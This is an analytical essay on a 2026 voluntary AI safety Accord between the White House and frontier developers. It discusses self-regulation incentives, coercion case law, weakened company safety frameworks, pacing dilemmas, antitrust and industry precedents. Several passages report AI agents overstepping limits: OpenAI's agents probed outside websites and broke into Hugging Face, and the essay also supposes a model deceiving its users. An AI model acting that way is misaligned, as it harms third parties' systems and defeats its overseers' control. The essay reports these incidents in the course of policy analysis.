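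Suppose an agent starts probing outside websites during training, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. The controls should detect it. If they don't, the internal team should find out why. The auditor should then judge whether the company's explanation is right, and the board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem. Banks use similar layers to manage financial risk.

None of the four undertakings sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, so a developer could carry out all of them and still release any model it liked. The Accord might lead to a restriction only indirectly, for example if an auditor found a serious fault and the board decided to delay a launch.

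Companies were also already taking some of the steps in the Accord, or had promised to, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Sanger thinks the Accord closely echoes the 2023 pledges but goes further in one respect. He reports that the companies agreed to place outside experts inside their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. But the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies only to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who could work from outside with much less access.

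### The Force and the December deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force gave the Accord something like an administrator. Stan reported that Jay Clayton, who leads the group, runs its working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Anthropic would be reporting these problems to Michael, the Pentagon official who justified blacklisting the company and still considered it a risk in November.

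The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days end around 12 February 2027. At that meeting it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

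On 3 December, members of the Force met all six signatories and set dates for carrying out the Accord. CNA (2026) published the main terms, which the table compares with the four undertakings. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns, at the meeting.

| Undertaking | What the companies should do | Date | How firm the wording is | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Announce a process for monitoring whether models behave as intended | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | Whether each company made an announcement |
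| **Internal controls** | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" | Little, unless a company publishes its standards |
| **Internal team** | Form it | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | Whether the company says it exists |
| **Outside auditor** | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | The auditor's name, if disclosed |
| **Board committee** | Meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" | Whether the company reports a meeting |

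The dates make the Accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. The steps with dates are also fairly easy. A large company can form a team and hire an auditor in four weeks, especially if it already employs safety staff and outside testers. The last step, a review by the board, is the most likely to expose a failure and has the weakest wording.

### Why a company would agree

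In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled polluting firms that adopt modest limits so that the public no longer finds it worthwhile to campaign for a law. In American data, they found that firms cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, and they treated higher membership as a sign that regulation was a greater threat.

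A simple inequality captures the basic idea. Let *v* be the cost of a voluntary commitment, *m* the cost of a mandate, and *p* the chance that the government imposes the mandate if the company refuses. If the commitment would remove that risk, a company that cares only about its expected costs accepts when

*v* < *p* × *m*

In practice, a company may sign and still face a mandate. If *q* is the chance of a mandate after signing, the commitment is worth making only when *v* < (*p* − *q*) × *m*. The figures below are invented and assume that a mandate would cost the company $400 million.

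| Invented case | Chance of a mandate if it refuses (*p*) | Chance if it signs (*q*) | Expected saving from signing | Cost of signing (*v*) | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates seem unlikely | 5% | 0% | $20 million | $30 million | No |
| Officials have just imposed one on a rival | 20% | 0% | $80 million | $30 million | Yes |
| The same, but signing gives little protection | 20% | 15% | $20 million | $30 million | No |
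| Mandates seem unlikely, but the company already does most of the work | 5% | 0% | $20 million | $2 million | Yes |

The June 2026 order would have moved many companies from the first case towards the second. Before the order, a developer could estimate *p* mainly from the actions of Congress, which had passed nothing. The order showed that officials could stop a model in one evening under an existing law, and might do so to a company that had just refused them. It may also have raised *m* by showing companies how much damage even a temporary shutdown could do. These effects are limited because the order was brief and its legal basis was doubtful.

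Anthropic's experience also bears on *q*. It had cooperated with officials before launching Fable 5 and lost the model anyway, so a rival might conclude that cooperation offers little protection. But OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 and was selling the model to everyone within two weeks. Companies probably paid more attention to OpenAI's result, because it showed what happened to a developer that agreed to a specific request.

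The threat can come from outside Washington. Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected "less federal pressure" on AI companies and that they would give safety less priority. In the inequality, she expected *p* to fall. But states passed their own laws in the meantime, and the companies could still worry about courts, customers and a future Congress.

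The fourth case in the table makes the Accord hard to interpret. On the day he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which should have lowered the companies' estimate of *p*. They signed anyway, perhaps because the four undertakings required little of them. Signing also improved their standing with the president and gave them something to show the public five weeks before an election. When a commitment requires little of a company, its agreement is weak evidence of whether it felt threatened.

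Commitments that demand more of a company are better evidence of whether it acted voluntarily. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, which suggests it would have launched sooner without government pressure. Zuckerberg, by contrast, praised the Accord as a significant step, according to The Western Journal.

The inequality treats a mandate purely as a burden, but OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal rules, and they may be trying to influence the mandate more than prevent it. The inequality also looks at one company at a time. If the whole industry has to look responsible to keep Congress away, each company would prefer its rivals to bear the expense. Signing together at the White House helped because everyone could see who had joined. Still, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch that day, according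 to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and neither company is among the signatories. Nobody is known to have punished them for not signing, although it is unclear whether Trump asked them to sign.

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents a model in which the quality of a voluntary agreement depends on how serious the background threat is and who has more bargaining power. A weak threat tends to produce a weak agreement. This applies fairly well to AI, and could explain why the June order obtained a new classifier and several promises from Anthropic, while the Accord mostly asked companies to organise what they were already doing. The comparison with pollution is limited because a regulator can measure a chimney's emissions, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of a model's safety. An AI company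 can therefore offer a commitment that looks stricter than it is more easily than a polluter can.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American courts have distinguished requests from threats mostly in free speech cases. The First Amendment bars the government from censoring people, and officials cannot avoid that ban by threatening a private company into censoring people for them.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found that compliance with a government body's requests can be involuntary even when that body has no power to punish anyone. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices mentioned that the commission could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books. He stopped selling them. The publishers sued and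 won because the Court rejected the commission's claim that it was only giving advice.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's head of insurance regulation, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. She allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. They also stressed that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it.

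The lower court in Vullo's case considered the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The Supreme Court treated these factors as useful guides, none of which settles a case alone.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone, because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the platforms to restrict their posts, or probably would in future. This was partly because the platforms had begun removing similar posts on their own judgement.

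The four guides give mixed results when applied to the GPT-5.6 request. Nobody has published the officials' exact words, so their tone is unknown, and no official is known to have mentioned consequences. The two White House offices had no power to forbid the launch, but after the June order OpenAI could easily have understood their request as a warning. A court would want to see the messages and OpenAI's internal discussion of them.

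Even clear proof of a threat might not be enough, because these cases protect speech, and courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as protected speech. A political essay written by a model is much more like a book than a working cyberattack is. The officials in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* were also accused of targeting particular ideas or advocates, while the request to OpenAI concerned who could use a model with strong hacking skills. The government could argue that it was limiting access to a dangerous tool, regardless of what anyone used it to say.

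Under *Murthy*, customers who lost access would have to show that OpenAI would have served them without the request, which would be difficult because OpenAI never disclosed its original launch plan. Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval would help them a lot. OpenAI could sue more easily because it received the request, but a company that complied to stay on good terms with officials is unlikely to sue them.

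The cases show that an arrangement doesn't become voluntary because officials call it voluntary. They don't show that every request from a powerful official is coercion, or that the government may never force a company to restrict a model. If Congress passed a licensing law, judges would assess the law itself, and the line between advice and threats would matter much less. The speech cases would help companies most against officials who punish them for their opinions. Anthropic won against the Pentagon in California on that basis.

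Testing agreements resemble these cases even less, because a developer that shares a model with evaluators has not agreed to silence anyone. It would probably need a different legal argument, perhaps about its trade secrets or the limits of an agency's powers.

### The investigations in the background

Several federal investigations could affect how a company interprets a government request. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If so, some of the companies were already under investigation when they signed the Accord, though they may not all have known it.

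FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. When the Force asks a company to report an incident, the request comes partly from the head of an agency that could sue that company. There is no public evidence that Ferguson has traded leniency for cooperation, as the NRA accused Vullo of doing, and he might keep the two roles carefully separate, but a nervous company would probably cooperate whether or not he does.

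The FTC could also make the Accord harder to break than its text suggests, because it has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive claims. If a developer announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had found serious gaps, the FTC could bring a case without any AI statute. Vaguer promises are safer for companies, because it would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

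Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September, according to Axios. His inquiry shows that companies could not avoid scrutiny just by pleasing Trump's party. Hawley will lose much of his influence over hearings and subpoenas in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, but Democrats have their own questions. In March, Sen. Mark Warner and five colleagues asked six AI companies about the Pentagon's access to their models, according to his office's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers* (2026).

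After the lunch on 29 September, Trump told reporters that the developers favoured "self-regulation" and that the country "automatically" had regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI, CityNews reported. His 2 June order directed prosecutors to prioritise cases in which people use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The main hacking statute generally requires intent, so it may not cover a company whose agents broke into another firm's systems by accident. But an executive whose company had just disclosed several break-ins would still have good reason to stay on good terms with the government.

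None of these investigations included a demand that a company restrict a model. They increase *p* generally, by giving officials more opportunities to impose something burdensome. They also make the companies' motives harder to separate, since a developer may improve its safeguards to satisfy the FTC, to prepare for Hawley's questions, or because its agents hacked someone.

### Two readings of the Accord

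Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sees the Accord as self-regulation. She called it "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Trump also sees it as self-regulation, but he approves of it. When a reporter asked whether the Accord was binding, he called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly, ending with "police yourselves".

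The text largely supports this reading. Each company designs its own controls, hires its own auditor and appoints its own board committee, and the Accord sets no penalty for failure. Sanger contrasts this with other dangerous industries, where drug companies cannot approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data center than to release the models that run in it. The companies' own systems had also failed to prevent a series of break-ins that summer, so another promise of internal monitoring is less reassuring.

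Others see the Accord as a beginning. According to NEPM, the text suggests that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. The December dates fit this reading better than Warren's, because a purely symbolic promise would not need a schedule. Government action has also followed voluntary steps before. Biden's executive order came within months of the 2023 pledges, and California later made the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks a legal duty.

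Congress could build on the Accord fairly easily. An outside auditor and a board committee would already exist, so a law could require the auditor to publish its findings and let officials act on them. The companies would also have less reason to complain about the cost of work they were already doing. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NEPM that reducing the risks required legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers. Audits alone would provide none of these, though a law that used them might provide liability and regulation.

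For now, Warren's reading of the Accord is more accurate. The suggestion about future laws doesn't commit anyone to supporting one, and the Force discussed no new rules at its first meeting. Trump also has little reason to turn the Accord into law, since he presents it as a substitute for regulation. A new Congress could change that, but the change would come from the election rather than from anything the companies signed.

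Better evidence should be available in early 2027. If a company misses the January date and officials do nothing, the Accord will look like a public relations exercise. If the Force's February report recommends a duty to disclose incidents or publish audits, the view that the Accord is a first step will become much more convincing. The most informative case would be a company that openly refused one of the steps, because its treatment would show the consequences of refusing.

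## Whether limits last when they become costly

The first deadlines under the Accord fall on 31 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether its signatories will keep to it. There is more evidence about older commitments. Companies made pledges to the Biden White House in 2023, several developers have since rewritten their safety frameworks, and federal measures on AI have been introduced and withdrawn under two presidents.

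Most limits require little sacrifice at first. A company that promised in 2023 to hold back any model it could not make safe gave up nothing until it had such a model. Whether a promise has ever stopped a company from doing something profitable is therefore more informative than how long the promise has existed.

### How sixteen companies followed up their 2023 pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They counted only evidence that the company itself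 had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had less time to act. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%. The lower figure is more plausible, because with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many companies earned those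 points only because they made no such models.

The pattern suggests that companies keep the promises that also help their business. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which is useful advertising. Good security for model weights is expensive, and customers rarely see it. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since a company has a legitimate reason to keep quiet about its security.

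The study also did not compare the companies with their own conduct before they signed, so it cannot show how much the pledges changed. The pledges survived Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order, and by their terms they apply until regulation covers the same issues. But the study's evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office, so its scores cover only the period when the administration that had obtained the pledges was still in power.

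### Frameworks that loosened between versions

Every company made roughly the same pledges in 2023, but each writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. The newest independent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but it left the grading to a panel of seven academics and governance experts. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, nine days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic.

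The Future of Life Institute gave AI companies' safety frameworks grades from B- to F. Anthropic received the B-, and two companies failed. Anthropic also had the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C overall. These grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

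The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how the wording loosened. It judged 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the governance criteria, and two more checked the results. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34% for an earlier version of its policy, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and the Canadian developer Cohere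 8%. The standard was deliberately high, but a company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 54%.

xAI was one of two companies that revised their frameworks while the researchers were at work. Its February 2025 draft committed it to letting outsiders test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, already exceeded the thresholds for hacking, so xAI removed them just when they would have begun to matter, though the draft was not yet binding and nobody has shown why xAI made the change.

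Google DeepMind made a subtler change. Its new framework let the company justify releasing a model by considering how much risk it added beyond that of competitors' models. If a rival had already released a model that helps people hack banks, a second model with the same ability would add less danger than the first did, so Google DeepMind could release it under this rule. Meta's framework and Anthropic's earlier policy also tied some safeguards to what rivals were doing. If every company judges its risk relative to the others, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

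Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a change is a correction or a retreat. Anthropic published an explanation when it made the largest change of this kind.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had promised to stop if a model reached a threshold and the company could not provide the required safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research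 group GovAI, called version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not establish that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the ambiguous evidence did not persuade them.

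It also complained that the federal government now favoured competitiveness and growth over safety, and it expected that no single company could provide the safeguards future models would need. It cited a RAND report that described security meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. An executive told Time, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

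The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report on its models. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but the company will grade its own progress towards them. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the risk reports with little or no redaction, though in February none of Anthropic's models was powerful enough to require this. These additions give outsiders more information, but none obliges the company to stop.

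Some critics saw the change as a breach of trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, examined how far Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the AI laboratories, said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the post's LessWrong copy asked where he had called it empty beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers spoke of moving goalposts, and the institute recommended that the company reverse the change.

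Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He thought that specific commitments had been a mistake and that public goals would work better, thezvi reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge the changes on their merits, and that it should be hard for companies to change a good policy for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. This is sensible advice for a technical standard, which engineers should correct as they learn more, but it is less convincing for a pledge to pause, which is meant to bind the company when it would rather continue.

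The difficulty of building adequate safeguards is also an odd reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had promised to stop in that situation. Its better argument is that stopping alone would leave less careful rivals in the lead and make nobody safer. That depends on how far ahead the rivals are and whether they would respond.

The pledge lasted about 29 months, and Anthropic never reported stopping a model because of it. The company wrote that it had met the policy's earlier requirements, such as classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, at a reasonable cost. It withdrew the pledge when it foresaw requirements it could not afford or could not meet alone.

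In the same week, however, Anthropic kept other limits despite the cost, giving up most of its military business rather than drop its two prohibitions for the Pentagon. A likely reason for the difference is that it could refuse those uses and still compete at the frontier, while a long pause would have made it fall behind. The prohibitions also applied to specific acts, so the company did not have to decide whether a model had crossed a vague threshold.

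### Why each company gains by releasing first

Game theorists call this problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies each have a powerful model with a dangerous ability. Each can restrict its model for six months while it builds better safeguards, or release it now. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

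| | **B restricts** | **B releases** |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B restricts its model, company A can earn 3 by doing the same or 4 by releasing and taking B's customers. If B releases, A earns 1 by restricting and 2 by releasing. Each company earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 2. They would have earned 3 each if both had restricted.

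Voluntary limits can last if the same choice returns with every new model. Suppose each company restricts until the other releases, after which both release in every later round. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company puts on the next round compared with the present one. Restricting forever brings 3 per round, which is worth 3 / (1 − *d*). Releasing while the other restricts brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*). Restricting is worth at least as much when *d* is 1/2 or more, so patient companies can sustain a limit without any law.

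Frontier developers may not be so patient. If a company believes that the first to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently, it will give later rounds little weight, so *d* is low. Each company must also be able to see whether the other is restricting, but much of what matters happens inside the laboratory before any release. A penalty would work even if the companies were impatient. With these payoffs, a fine of more than 1 point for releasing early would make restriction the better choice whatever the rival did.

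In 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, Semafor reported. Later that year, in July, AI company staff signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming rapid growth in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said developers had to coordinate to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

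Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, but it could not coordinate the industry alone. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that no general slowdown was necessary. If one company keeps releasing models, that can be enough to make the others abandon their limits.

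The argument also conveniently lets each company blame its rivals for a release it wanted to make anyway. The companies' conduct in 2026 doesn't fit the table perfectly. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused some training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, without waiting for others to join them. Some of these decisions may have been good for the company regardless of what its rivals did. A model that deceives its users or breaks into other firms exposes its developer to lawsuits and embarrassment, so the payoff for releasing it may be lower than 4. The dilemma is most serious when the harm would fall mainly on strangers, or would come too late to trace to a particular model.

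### The antitrust obstacle to a joint limit

The most obvious way for the companies to relieve competitive pressure would be to agree on a limit together, but American law makes that risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei can legally delay a Claude model on his own, but if he and Altman agreed that neither would release a new model before March, their customers would have fewer products to choose from, and an enforcer could treat the arrangement as a cartel.

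In an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors without human help, the Anthropic Institute called for a slowdown. Felstead (2026) then warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Fear of an antitrust investigation may also discourage milder forms of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, listed joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources among the useful projects that companies might avoid for this reason.

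The antitrust risk of cooperation between companies depends heavily on which legal test a court applies. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever their benefits. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits against the damage to competition. A shared database of jailbreaks would probably do well under the second test. A joint pause is harder to defend, because holding back products is its aim rather than a side effect. Lawfare suggests that Congress create safe harbours to protect defined kinds of safety cooperation from prosecution. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

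The FTC was investigating several AI laboratories in the autumn of 2026, so their lawyers had good reason to be careful about agreements between them. But antitrust law does not explain why a company drops a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic did in February. It also permits limits imposed by statute, since companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. A federal rule could therefore remove the advantage of releasing first without the companies needing a private agreement.

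### How long federal measures stood

The government also has difficulty keeping limits in place. It doesn't lose customers to competitors as companies do, but its measures can offend allies, industries and voters, and a later administration can often cancel them with a signature. The table shows how long the main federal measures had lasted by early December 2026, including those that opposed limits as well as those that imposed them.

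| Measure | Began | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biden's duty to report on frontier models** | 30 October 2023 | Just under 15 months | A new president, on his first day |
| **Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI** | August 2024 | More than two years so far | Not known to have ended; renegotiated under Trump |
| **Trump's order against state AI laws** | 11 December 2025 | Almost a year so far | Still in force |
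| **Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic** | 3 March 2026 | 23 days for one; about nine months so far for the other | A judge suspended the first; an appeals court upheld the second |
| **Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | 12 June 2026 | 18 days | The commerce secretary who had imposed them |
| **Limits on GPT-5.6's customers** | 26 June 2026 | 13 days | A public launch, to which no official is known to have objected |

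The measures that restricted particular models lasted the shortest time. Biden's reporting duty ended only after a change of president, but Lutnick withdrew the export controls himself. He faced protests, a lawsuit and doubts about his legal authority, so keeping the controls would have become harder each week.

A short restriction has not necessarily failed, because it can reasonably end once its purpose is met. Anthropic repaired the weakness that had alarmed officials, and the export controls had effects that outlasted them, such as Fable 5's stricter classifier. Anthropic's own restriction on Mythos-class models was also short, lasting only 63 days before the company began selling Fable 5 to the public.

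The testing agreements are the most durable of the safety measures. They survived a change of president, probably because they require little of developers and give officials information that both administrations wanted. The promises that companies kept best after 2023 also required little of them.

Personnel changes were enough to weaken the testing agreements without ending them. The testing center lost two directors between April and July 2026, and officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. A developer could therefore still be submitting models under a 2024 agreement while the public learned much less from the tests than before.

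Statutes have lasted longer. Lutnick drew his power from a 2018 act of Congress that three successive administrations have been able to use, though he used it only briefly. California's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework has applied since January 2026, and a new governor could not revoke it alone. A statute can still lose its effect if officials choose not to enforce it, but repealing it would require a vote, which is slower and more visible than issuing a new executive order or revising a company policy.

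### Chemical plants without sanctions

The chemical industry promised better behaviour to recover the public's trust before AI companies did. In December 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in the ten years to 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and required every member to take part.

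The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not what they had to achieve. A company had to work continuously on reducing its waste, for instance, but chose its own target. It also assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had expelled nobody for that reason.

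*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked. It used emissions reports that federal law had required from factories since 1987, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms over ten years. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility with others of its size and type. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

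In the main comparisons, members of the programme cleaned up more slowly than other firms, even though they started out dirtier than similar companies and so had more room to improve. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

King and Lenox concluded that opportunism was the likely explanation. A poor performer could join for the good name and do little, because its membership looked the same to outsiders as any other firm's. In a later paper, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox pointed out that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, so a single firm has a reason to leave the effort to others.

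The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that they improved no faster. When the researchers controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. The study measured only pollution, while the codes also covered accidents, transport and workers' safety.

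The industry later tightened the programme. By October 2002, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders verified. King's later view, presented in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, is that effective programmes depend on outside pressure, usually from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks on compliance.

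The comparison with AI holds best for the design of the promises. The Accord, like the chemical codes, mostly sets out what companies should organise. It provides for an outside auditor from the beginning, whereas the chemical industry added one only after a decade. But AI has nothing like the public emissions reports that allowed King and Lenox to detect the difference between members and other companies. The closest equivalent, the study of the 2023 pledges, had to rely on what the companies chose to publish about themselves.

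The two industries also differ in how the harm arises. A chemical plant pollutes every day, so researchers can measure a trend over ten years. The worst AI accidents may be rare and sudden, and several years without one would be little evidence of whether a company's safeguards were adequate. But only about five companies build the leading American models, compared with the 1,500 firms in the chemical study, so it is harder for one company's poor conduct to go unnoticed among the others.

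### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and presses them to improve. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in a detailed 1994 study, judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

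The institute could report a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency with the power to close it. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. Each time the commission then carried out its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Two referrals in about twenty years are few, but plant managers knew the institute could also refer them if they ignored it.

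This evidence is weaker than the chemical study's. It rests on one scholar's judgement, and nobody can observe how many accidents would have happened without the institute. The commission also tightened its own supervision after Three Mile Island, which may have caused some of the improvement.

Like nuclear power, AI has few operators, and one company's accident can damage the rest, but AI companies face more competition. Regulation shielded many electricity companies from rivals in those years, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor. In the payoff table's terms, the gain from breaking ranks was small. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a developer that tells an industry body about its weaknesses may help a rival.

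The federal government has shown that it is a credible threat to AI developers, since it took Fable 5 off the market in one evening. But the nuclear commission could send inspectors who knew reactors, and it based its decision on what they found, while Lutnick relied little on the government's own specialists. If a developer fears that officials will act whatever the specialists find, it has less reason to tell an auditor about a weakness, because officials might hear about it before it is fixed.
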